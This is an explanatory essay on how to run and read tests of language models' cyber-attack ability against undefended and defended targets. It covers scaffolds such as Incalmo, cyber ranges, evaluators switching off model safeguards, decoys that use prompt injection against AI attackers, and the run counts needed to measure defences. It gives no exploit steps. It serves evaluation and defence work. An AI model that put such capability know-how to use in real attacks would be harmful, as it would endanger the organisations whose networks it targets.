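# When to test language models' cyber-attack capability against defended targets

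## Attack tests, targets and defences

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can carry out a computer attack, usually without human help. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to judge how much a model could help an attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber ability of leading models since 2023. Evaluators usually build the targets themselves, and for most of the field's short history those targets have had no defences. Real organisations defend their networks, some well and many badly. Evaluators therefore have to decide when to add defences to a test and how to interpret the resulting scores.

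### How a test runs

A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to attack anything. A scaffold is software that turns the model's output into actions, returns the results and prompts the model again. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack as a loop. The attacker picks a task, such as scanning a network or taking over a server, tries to carry it out, updates what it knows about the network and the machines it controls, and picks the next task. The loop ends when the attacker reaches its goals or runs out of time.

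The scaffold can greatly affect how often a model's attacks succeed. Singer and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 through 40 simulated networks in two scaffolds. In the plainer one, the model wrote low-level commands itself and obtained a critical asset (an important machine or set of data) in 3 networks. In the other, the model only planned while conventional programs carried out each step, and it succeeded in 37. When the researchers replaced the high-level planning tasks with a menu of 19 low-level ones, none of the ten models they tried succeeded in any of ten networks. A success rate therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and evaluators put considerable work into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, scaffolds and computing budget.

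The evaluator also chooses where the attack begins and what its goal is. Many tests skip the initial break-in. In AISI's simulated networks, for example, the attacker has just gained access (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). But in one of Singer and colleagues' networks, the model started outside with little more than a range of internet addresses. Singer and colleagues set the goal of copying out key data files in ten of their networks, and of gaining full administrative control of key machines in the other thirty.

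Every run has a limit on time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Singer and colleagues allowed 75 minutes per trial. AISI allows 100 million tokens for a long simulated attack. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A model that fails within one limit might succeed with a higher one. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens.

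A test's results depend on how its success check defines success. Singer and colleagues' headline figure counts a network as a success if the attacker obtained at least one critical asset in at least one of five trials. A model that succeeds only one time in five can therefore get a perfect score. They also counted how many of the five trials succeeded, which is closer to what most people mean by a success rate. By that measure, the better scaffold succeeded in all five trials on 28 of the 40 networks.

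### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise that the attacker solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Suppose an evaluator sets up a website for an imaginary bookshop, leaves a flaw in its search page and stores the string "blue-heron-41" in a file that only the site's administrator should be able to read. The model gets the site's address and a budget, and it passes if it returns the string.

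Grading is easy because a program only has to compare two strings. But Ghanem points out that the result is all or nothing and doesn't show how close the model came. He also describes the usual CTF as, at best, a handful of connected software containers that are all visible to each other, and says that CTFs with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an attack takes many steps. For example, a range might simulate a freight company with fifteen machines in three segments: office computers, servers, and a payroll system that accepts connections only from two administrators' machines. The model starts on a receptionist's computer with her ordinary account, and its goal is to copy the payroll database. To get there, it has to explore, gain further access, remember in one part of the network what it found in another,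 and back out of dead ends. A single step it cannot complete ends the attack, so evaluators often give partial credit for milestones.

Ranges are older than language models, and Ghanem thinks their largest market is still training people. The two types also don't cover everything that evaluators now run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes three suites: short tasks on single skills, multi-stage attack scenarios, and attacks on current off-the-shelf products in which nobody has planted a flaw. A model that fails against a target with a planted flaw has missed something that was there, whereas a target without one may have had nothing to find.

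### Four kinds of defence

SPARTA, a public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and countermeasures to them, sorts defences into tactics such as hardening, isolation, detection, deception and eviction. For attack tests, it is more useful to sort defences into four groups, because each group changes the attacker's situation in a different way.

- Preventive controls block an action without human involvement. Access policies, patches, encryption and barriers between network segments all belong here. They close routes or make them longer, and they are in place before the attack starts. They do not react, so a model can fail against the same control a hundred times and lose only budget.
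- Automated detection and blocking means software that looks for malicious activity and raises an alert, stops the activity, or both. Endpoint protection, which runs on the individual machine, is a common form. The attacker's choice of method now carries a price, since a conspicuous action may cost it a tool or a foothold. But an alert that leads to no action has no effect on whether the attack succeeds. It enters the results only if the evaluator counts alerts.
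- Live response brings in an active defender, a person or AI agent who watches the network and acts during the attack, for instance by disabling an account or disconnecting a machine. The target no longer holds still. Access that the attacker won at noon may be gone by one o'clock, so slowness becomes a weakness.
- Deception puts false services, files or accounts in the attacker's way. These use up its budget, mislead it and can give away its presence. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) tested decoy services as a defence against attacking language models, with prompt injection (text planted to redirect the model that reads it) as the weapon. For comparison, the researchers ran the attackers with no defence at all, and most of them broke in reliably.

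Real defences fall into more than one of these groups. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in simulated networks as defenders. The agents closed weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded to them. If the attacker then succeeds less often, the cause might just as easily be a weakness the defender fixed in the first few minutes as anything it did after noticing the intruder, so reporting only that a defender was added does not describe what changed.

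### Safeguards in the model

All four kinds protect the target, whereas a developer's safeguards make the model harder to misuse, whatever the target. These safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, account monitoring and user bans. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests of attempts to talk a model out of its rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such figures don't measure whether a company's network would survive an attack. They also matter less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because, as AISI notes, users can remove the safeguards. Protection then depends mostly on the target's own defences.

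Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards because a refusal and a failed attack can look identical in a score. AISI did so for Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Evaluators who can't switch safeguards off may have to leave a model out of their results. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's "o" models or GPT-5 because a safeguard on the public service stopped them from executing attacks.

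When safeguards are switched off for a test, the result describes an attacker who has already got past them. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker, unlike one in a controlled test, would have to get past safeguards, gain initial access and "avoid or outpace any detection or security team".

### Capability and resilience

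Attack tests can measure how capable a model is of carrying out attacks or how well a target withstands them.

Security teams have long worked on resilience. In an assumed-breach simulation, testers start from inside an organisation's live network and carry out real attacks on it, so that the organisation can find its weak points and fix them. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, took over the format and changed what was under examination. They gave language models the attacker's part on a realistic test network, in order to evaluate the models. (They also wanted to know whether such models could offer affordable security testing to small firms and charities, which is the resilience question again.)

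An evaluator comparing models keeps the target and its defences the same, while one comparing defences keeps the attacker the same. The actions in the two exercises may be identical.

A score from a defended run reflects both the attacker's ability and the defender's. In a test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacking agent took over 11 of 13 machines on a simulated enterprise network with no defender. When an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 defended the network, the number fell by 45%, which works out at 6. When a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended it, the attacker took 11 again. The smaller model had detected the intrusion ten times faster, but it failed to replace compromised credentials and locked itself out. The exact sizes of these differences deserve little weight because they are counts of machines in a single scenario, but the attacker and the network were the same throughout.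 Someone who saw only one of these results might judge the attacking model mediocre or formidable, depending on which defender it had faced.

### Undefended and defended success rates

What repairs this is a comparison with the same attack on the same target without the defences. Write p_u for the undefended baseline, the model's success rate against a target with no added protection, monitoring or response. Write p_d for its success rate in defended runs, that is, on the same attack task with one or more stated defences in place. Then:

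relative success under defence = p_d / p_u

This is the success rate with the defence divided by the success rate without it. A value of 1 means the defence made no difference to the success rate, and a value of 0 means it stopped every attack that would otherwise have worked.

Suppose one model reaches its goal in 20 of 100 undefended runs and 10 of 100 defended runs. A second model, tested on a different network with different defences, reaches its goal in 80 of 100 undefended runs and 10 of 100 defended runs. Both have a p_d of 0.10, but relative success is 0.5 for the first model and 0.125 for the second, because the defences cut the first model's success rate by half and the second's by seven-eighths.

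The ratio is meaningful only if the scaffold, starting position, goal, budget and success check are the same in the defended and undefended tests. It also applies only to a particular pairing of model and defence, because a control that halves one model's success may have little effect on a better model. A target described as undefended may still have some defences. Singer and colleagues describe their networks as having no defenders, yet firewalls between segments still blocked some routes. Those firewalls were part of the task as set, so p_u includes their effect, and an evaluator who reports p_u has to state which defences were already there.

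### When the baseline is close to zero

The ratio works only if p_u is above zero. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports 85 runs in which a model attacked a Windows machine on its own. The model was good at identifying open ports and services, but every attempt to exploit one failed. If an evaluator then added patches, endpoint protection and analysts, the score would stay at zero. This is a floor effect, in which scores are too low to show differences between models or between defences. Singer and colleagues left detection and blocking out of their design, as they say earlier evaluations did, and named defenders as a subject for future work.

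Baselines have since risen for the strongest models. AISI reported that by May 2026 a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company, in 6 of 10 attempts. Baselines are still low for weaker models and on harder ranges, and the systems that matter most are hard to attack. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cyber capability partly in terms of "many hardened real-world critical systems".

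If a model seldom succeeds against an undefended target, comparing its final success rates with and without defences would show very little. With a p_u of 0.02 and a defence that halves success, 100 runs on each side would yield about two successes without the defence and one with it, a difference that chance often produces. But the final score leaves out what happens earlier in an attack. A model that fails at the twentieth step has already completed nineteen, and a defender might have noticed, blocked or answered any of them.

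## Why tests usually begin without defences

Evaluators leave defences out of a first test partly for practical reasons. Ghanem said in February 2025 that the people who could build a realistic defended range are mostly busy defending real networks. AISI also often has little time with a new model before its release, and defended ranges are slow to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

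Two arguments for starting without defences would apply even if ranges cost nothing. The first is that a model that fails against an undefended target would also fail against a defended one, so the defended test is unnecessary. The second is that when successes are rare, evaluators need a very large number of defended runs to measure the defence's effect.

### The upper-bound argument

Defences exist to make attacks harder. If that is all they do, then on any given target the defended success rate cannot exceed the undefended one:

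p_d ≤ p_u

If a model cannot reach a freight company's payroll database when nobody is monitoring the network, it will not reach it when analysts are on shift and access rules are stricter. An evaluator who has seen the model fail without defences can therefore skip the test with them.

The argument works only for failures, because a p_u of 0.9 is compatible with any p_d from 0 to 0.9. When Claude Mythos Preview first completed one of AISI's ranges, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

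### The inability safety case

Developers use similar reasoning when they argue that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a given setting. In the simplest kind, an inability argument, the developer argues that the system "is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to" (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

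AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), divides cyber risk into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. Targets range from soft targets to hardened critical national infrastructure, such as well-protected energy or water systems. The developer has to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system lacks those capabilities, it is unlikely to be dangerous in the harder cases.

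In the worked example, the worry is that a model would help someone with technical skills but little security knowledge to find and exploit flaws in national infrastructure. The developer tests the model on two sets of CTFs, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. If the model performs below the level of a security worker with one to three years' experience, the developer concludes that it does not provide this help.

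The template requires the developer to justify the large step from a model failing CTFs to it being unable to attack a power station. Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. One is that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on. The inference from easy tasks to hard ones is also probabilistic. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, AISI's summary of the paper, says that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is "very likely" incapable of harder ones. AISI adds that confidence in the argument should fall as a model's scores approach the danger threshold.

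An undefended test relies on the same inference as Goemans and colleagues, with the undefended network as the easy case and the defended network as the hard one. They do not discuss switching a target's defences on and off.

### Where the bound breaks

The inequality holds if a defence closes routes and opens none, but some defences may open routes. Security software can have flaws, and it often has extensive powers over the machines it protects. Suppose the freight company installs a monitoring product on all fifteen machines and manages it from one console. A model that could never have crossed from the office computers to the payroll system might now do so by taking over the console, and p_d would be higher than p_u. This objection is sound in principle, but attack tests on language models have so far provided little evidence of how often it would matter.

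Defenders also make mistakes, but most mistakes don't break the upper bound. A mistake breaks it only if it gives the attacker something that the undefended network did not. The AI defender that locked itself out in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was no better than having no defender, which is the worst outcome the upper-bound argument allows.

Even specialists make configuration errors. Help Net Security reported that the US security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. A misconfiguration still gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to the AISI statement that Mathur quotes. AISI has also had models search its own research platform for errors. For under £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step path by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data.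 AISI thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it. Neither system has an undefended version for comparison, so these cases do not show p_d rising above p_u, but they are a reason to doubt that a network is as hard to attack as its design suggests.

The bound also depends on an accurate p_u, which a weak test can understate. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded zero for all of them. A poor scaffold can also lower the result. Xu, Stokes and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOATTACKER*, got poor results when they simply asked GPT-4 for attack commands, but the same model completed all 14 of their attack tasks in their scaffold. Singer and colleagues'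 two scaffolds are a later example. A real attacker with a better setup could therefore do better against a defended target than the evaluator's model did against an undefended one. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might train a model on private vulnerability data that evaluators don't have.

Finally, the inequality compares one target with and without its defences, not a simulated network with a real one. An undefended range may lack weaknesses that a defended company has, such as careless staff or a forgotten server.

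Of these exceptions, the understated baseline has the most evidence. Testers can fix it with a larger budget or a better scaffold, but not by adding defences, which is another reason to get the undefended test right first.

### What zero successes rule out

A test estimates p_u from a limited number of runs, and a score of zero does not mean that p_u is zero. If a model's true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. With p at 26%, that chance is about 5%. Ten failures therefore rule out rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, and leave everything below that open. For n failed runs, the general formula is:

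upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Few cyber range tests have enough runs to put a low upper bound on the success rate when every run fails. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used five runs on The Last Ones, and five failures would leave open a success rate of up to 45%. The 85 failed runs in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* lower the bound to about 3.5%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 runs without a success.

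Even a 3.5% bound on the success rate may be too high, because an attacker who succeeds at that rate and can try twenty times has about an even chance of getting in at least once, provided that nobody notices the failures and stops the retries. The bound also applies only to repeats of one attack on one target with one setup, so running the same range 299 times would provide no evidence about a different network.

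Under the upper-bound argument, therefore, ten failures without defences show at best that p_d is probably below 26%, not that it is zero.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Now suppose that the model sometimes succeeds and the evaluator wants to know whether a defence helps. The evaluator runs the attack n times without the defence and n times with it, then compares the success rates. Two conventions determine how large n has to be. With a 5% significance level, a useless defence will appear to make a difference in only 5% of such experiments. With 80% power, a defence that has the assumed effect will show up in 80% of them. The standard approximation for the number of runs on each side is:

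n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_u(1 − p_u) + p_d(1 − p_d)] / (p_u − p_d)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two success rates, and the denominator is the square of the difference the evaluator hopes to detect.

The number of runs needed to detect a defence that halves success depends on the success rate without it. If the defence cuts the rate from 4% to 2%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs with the defence and the same number without it. If it cuts the rate from 60% to 30%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.09, or about 40 of each. Relative success is 0.5 in both cases, but the first experiment is almost thirty times as large.

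The table extends the calculation to other baselines. The costs assume AISI's figure of $85 for a run of 100 million tokens.

| Success without defence | Success with defence | Runs on each side | Cost of both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 | about $390,000 |
| 4% | 2% | about 1,140 | about $190,000 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 | about $73,000 |
| 20% | 10% | about 200 | about $34,000 |
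| 60% | 30% | about 40 | about $7,000 |
| 80% | 40% | about 20 | about $3,400 |

(The formula is rough for small samples, and an exact test would need somewhat more runs in the last two rows.)

The floor effect arises because halving an already low baseline success rate, p_u, roughly doubles the number of runs needed. The random variation shrinks with the success rate, but the squared difference shrinks faster.

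With the sample sizes that evaluators normally use for ranges, a model must succeed surprisingly often without a defence before a test can show that the defence works. With ten runs with the defence and ten without, a defence that stops every attack gives a statistically significant result only if the model succeeded at least five times without it, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had added a perfect defence and the model had failed all ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 21% of the time.

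Comparisons between models have the same problem. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

Evaluators can save some runs by deciding during a test whether to continue. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. But it still takes a great many runs to distinguish a 4% success rate from a 2% one.

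A success rate near zero makes reductions much harder to detect than increases. If a model succeeds 2% of the time without a defence, and a flaw in the defence raises this to 20%, the same formula gives about 45 runs with the defence and 45 without as enough to detect the change. An evaluator who suspects that a security product has opened a new route of attack can therefore test for it with few runs, even with a model that almost always fails.

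### After the baseline rises

As p_u rises from near zero, the upper bound rules out less and a defended test takes fewer resources. Both arguments are good reasons to measure p_u first, but neither justifies omitting defended tests for a model that regularly succeeds.

An evaluator also cannot work out p_d from a rising p_u. On Irregular's single-skill tasks, the average success rate in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but the rate in evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. A defence that depends on noticing the attacker might therefore work about as well against Astra as against Sol, despite Astra's higher attack scores.

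Some decisions depend directly on p_d. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Failure against undefended targets might be evidence that a model can't do this, subject to the exceptions above, but success against them cannot establish that it can.

Ghanem would introduce at least one kind of defence much earlier. He said he would probably want to check first how well an agent can avoid a monitoring system. Testing this early is compatible with the sample-size calculation if the evaluator counts alerts as well as completed attacks, because a failed attack can still set off an alarm.

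AISI warned after the Mythos Preview test that ranges without defences would stop showing differences between the strongest models. It planned to add endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy, whose results AISI published in December 2026, had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI agent responded to the attacks.

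## Measuring models that rarely complete an attack

When p_u is close to zero, evaluators can still record how far each failed run got. They can also try to raise p_u by giving the model a later starting point, a better scaffold, hints, more tokens or more attempts. Each of these methods yields more information than a set of zero scores, but each changes what the score means, and some give the model advantages that a real attacker seldom has.

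### Milestone scoring

In milestone scoring, the evaluator divides an attack into steps and counts how many the model completes. AISI does this on The Last Ones, in which the attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the attack's 32 steps into 9 milestones, which include scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out what a compiled program does.

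In April 2026, AISI reported results from ten runs each of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of its 10 runs. A pass-or-fail score would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as every weaker model AISI had tried, even though it got about halfway through the attack on average.

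Most of the six-step gap between the two models' averages comes from Mythos Preview's three completed runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average. Someone who saw only the averages might think Mythos Preview got six steps further in every run.

An average number of steps also doesn't determine a completion rate. If a run ends at the first failed step, a model with a 95.3% chance of completing each of the 32 steps will average about 16 steps and finish about 21% of its runs. A model that always completes the first 16 steps and always fails the seventeenth will also average 16, but it will never finish a run. Opus 4.6's ten failures suggest that some later step was a real obstacle, though a model with a 21% completion rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

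Counting steps gives each one the same weight, so a routine scan counts as much as the final theft. If AISI reported the 9 milestones instead of the 32 steps, the apparent gap between two models could change even if neither model had done anything differently.

For testing defences, the point at which runs end is more useful than the average. Suppose 18 of 20 undefended runs get past step 12, but only 9 of 20 do once the evaluator adds a control there. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the control very probably had an effect, even if no run finished. The evaluator would learn nothing from these runs about a control that protects step 30, because hardly any of them would reach it.

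### Starting part-way along the attack

An evaluator who wants to test a late step of an attack can start the model close to it. This might be necessary if the model would otherwise get stuck earlier. For example, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI points out that this doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

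The evaluator could start the model at the edge of the industrial section, with the accounts and machines that an attacker would control by then. The result is a conditional success rate, the chance that an attacker who has got that far will complete the attack.

Starting runs partway through an attack can greatly reduce the number needed to measure a defence's effect. Suppose a model gets through the first half of an attack 10% of the time, and from there completes the second half 20% of the time, for an overall success rate of 2%. If a defence in the second half halves the success rate there, an evaluator who runs the whole attack has to distinguish 2% from 1%, which takes about 2,300 runs with the defence and 2,300 without. An evaluator who starts every run at the halfway point has to distinguish 20% from 10%, which takes about 200 of each. The shorter runs should also be cheaper.

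The main danger is that the evaluator's starting point differs from what a successful attacker would have at that stage. A model that reaches the halfway point by itself has probably collected passwords and learned which machines connect to each other. The conditional rate will be too low if the evaluator gives the model less than that, and too high if the evaluator supplies a list of everything useful. Multiplying 10% by 20% is valid only if the starting points match. One way to match them is to save the state of the few runs that got halfway unaided and restart from those copies.

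AISI's completion rates are conditional on a successful break-in, since its ranges begin after that point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement alone, but the first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

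### A better scaffold

Singer and colleagues reported the most striking change in a low baseline. On the same 40 networks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3 with one of their scaffolds and 37 with the other.

Singer and colleagues call this set of networks MHBench. Each network has 22 to 50 machines. A program generated the layouts of 30 networks to resemble real ones, and the researchers based the other 10 on earlier research and public reports of real attacks, such as the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. All the weaknesses are of known kinds, including unpatched software and passwords stored in plain text. Each network has 2 to 48 critical assets and takes 5 to 104 tasks to attack.

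The researchers calculated that running nine systems with ten models on every network could cost $270,000 and take 937 days, so they first tried the earlier systems on ten networks. Four of these used language models and one, Caldera, was a conventional attack tool with more than 1,000 actions. None made much progress. The best was a plain setup in which Sonnet 4 wrote commands, guided by a prompt the researchers had developed with an expert at an AI company. This setup later scored 3 out of 40.

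To find out why the models failed so often, Singer and colleagues compared their logs with reference solutions. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the tasks a model attempted were irrelevant to the attack. Even when a task was relevant, the commands were often wrong. The record of each run, which the model had to reread as it went along, also filled up with unneeded output. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

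The new scaffold, Incalmo, has the model choose among five high-level tasks, which conventional programs then carry out: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching for information, and copying data out. Incalmo also keeps a database of what the attack has found so far, which the model can query for possible routes to a machine. With this scaffold, Sonnet 4 obtained at least half of the critical assets in 21 of the 40 networks, whereas the earlier setup never obtained more than 24% of them in any network. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

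Sonnet 4 could plan a long attack well enough, and its score of 3 out of 40 without Incalmo now looks more like a measure of how badly it wrote commands and kept track of the attack. Before Incalmo, an evaluator could reasonably have concluded from that score that the model was unable to attack networks of this kind, and that testing it against defences would waste money. The model was the same in both tests, so the first result supported a conclusion about the setup and only a much weaker one about the model.

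Crediting the model with all 37 networks would be too generous, though, because Incalmo's programs have a good deal of attacking expertise built in. Those programs cover only published vulnerabilities. Caldera's failure suggests that conventional programs aren't enough without a model, but Caldera differs from Incalmo in more than lacking a model. A fairer control would keep Incalmo's programs and replace the model with a simple rule for choosing tasks.

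An estimate of the danger to a network should cover the model and its scaffold together, since an attacker can use conventional programs too. But Incalmo makes models harder to compare because it narrows the differences between them. It succeeded in 6 to 9 of ten networks with each of ten models, including small, cheap ones. A scaffold like this is better suited to testing defences, where a high p_u with almost any model is an advantage.

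Extra tools can also make a model perform worse. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test on a public set of CTFs in which a persistent terminal and web search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 17.5% to 20%. The same tools lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to between 10% and 15%. The set has 40 tasks, so these differences are only one to three tasks, and both models date from 2024. Still, an evaluator who tries only one setup can't tell whether it suits the model.

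### Hints and help with single steps

A hint gives the model information it would otherwise have to find. In the freight company example, the evaluator might tell the model that the payroll system accepts connections only from two administrators' machines. If the model then succeeds much more often, it was probably failing before because it couldn't find the route. If it still fails, the obstacle is likely something else.

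The evaluator can also do a step for the model. Singer and colleagues did something close to this when they tested whether a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could replace Incalmo's conventional programs on three networks. When the model planned the attack and carried out all five kinds of task, it succeeded on none of the networks. They then had it carry out one kind of task while the programs handled the other four. When the model handled only movement between machines, the attack succeeded on all three networks. They also saw promise in its scanning, privilege escalation and data theft.

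These results are compatible with each other because small failure rates accumulate. If a model carries out each of five tasks successfully 70% of the time, and the attack requires all five, it will succeed only 17% of the time. With conventional programs that never fail at the other four, it will succeed 70% of the time. A real attack may need the same kind of task dozens of times, which lowers the unassisted rate further. (Three networks are too few for a precise estimate of any of these rates, and Singer and colleagues limited the model to ten interactions per task to save money.)

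Even just telling a model whether its answer is correct can affect its score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers gave models several chances to answer and, in some runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the extra chances raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, feedback made no significant difference. In AISI's cyber tests in the same study, models were also told whether they had completed the task. An attacker would often, but not always, know this anyway, for example by opening the stolen file.

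An assisted success rate measures something narrower than p_u, and evaluators should report the two separately. The hint about the administrators' machines may give away the only difficult discovery in the attack. But some attackers have inside information, and a test of that threat should include the hint.

### Larger token budgets

The evaluator can continue runs that ended because the budget ran out, then plot the success rate at each budget size.

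AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports such curves from AISI and Irregular. AISI ran a set of private cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens each. Runs that long exceed what a model can read at once, so the scaffold compressed the earlier record. About 8% of the tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so steady gains require exponentially growing budgets.

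A low token limit affects the hardest tasks most because it cuts off long attacks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. AISI also estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same chance of completing a task that would take about 14 hours.

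If a model's success rate is still rising with more tokens when the test ends, the measured rate is only a lower bound. A flat curve is harder to interpret. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* shows curves for five models on The Last Ones, three of which were still improving when their runs ended. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it could do no better. Its plateau is good evidence that more tokens won't help it in this scaffold but, given Incalmo's results, weaker evidence about what a better scaffold could do.

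Giving each run a larger token budget doesn't necessarily reduce the total tokens needed to test a defence. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. To detect a defence that halves success, an evaluator would need about 900 runs with the defence and 900 without at the smaller budget, but only about 120 of each at the larger one. If every run used its full budget, the test would take 3.6 billion tokens at the smaller budget and 12 billion at the larger one. The better reason to use the larger budget is that a serious attacker could afford it. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

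Irregular has proposed using cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, to guide how much to spend. The figure is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success would be the most economical for an attacker, and it may be well below the budget at which the model is most capable.

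A long run also favours the attacker. AISI notes that its ranges impose no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert, so a model can use its last 50 million tokens to try one conspicuous action after another. Against a live defender, the model might lose its access before it could use all of those tokens. If p_u is measured with 100 million tokens, low relative success under defence may partly reflect the loss of these late attempts. Measuring p_u and p_d at several token budgets would show how much of the difference depends on long runs.

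### Repeated attempts

If an attacker can try more than once, the success rate of a single attempt understates the danger. With a success rate of p per attempt and k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model completes an attack in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The attacker therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that looks nearly harmless in a single run could be a serious threat to a defender who faces twenty attempts.

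But attempts on the same network often fail for the same reason. Suppose a model always breaks into 5 of 100 networks and never breaks into the other 95. Its average success rate is 5%. After twenty attempts on every network, it will still have broken into 5, instead of the 64 that the formula predicts.

Singer and colleagues' results are closer to this pattern than to independence. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, in some trials on 9 and in none on 3, so at least 149 of the 200 trials succeeded. If every trial had the same 75% chance of success, the model would fail all five on about one network in a thousand, but it did so on three of the 40. Singer and colleagues found that these three networks required scans from both outside and inside the network, and that the model seemed not to understand that the two could give different results. More attempts wouldn't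 have done much to correct that misunderstanding.

An evaluator can check for this by repeating the attack several times on each of several targets and recording each target's results separately. For one target, the formula is reasonable if the evaluator resets the range before each attempt and the model's choices vary enough from run to run. It still describes an attacker who gets a fresh target each time, with defenders who have not been alerted. On a real network, someone may patch the flaw or change the passwords after the first failed attempt, which would change p for the second.

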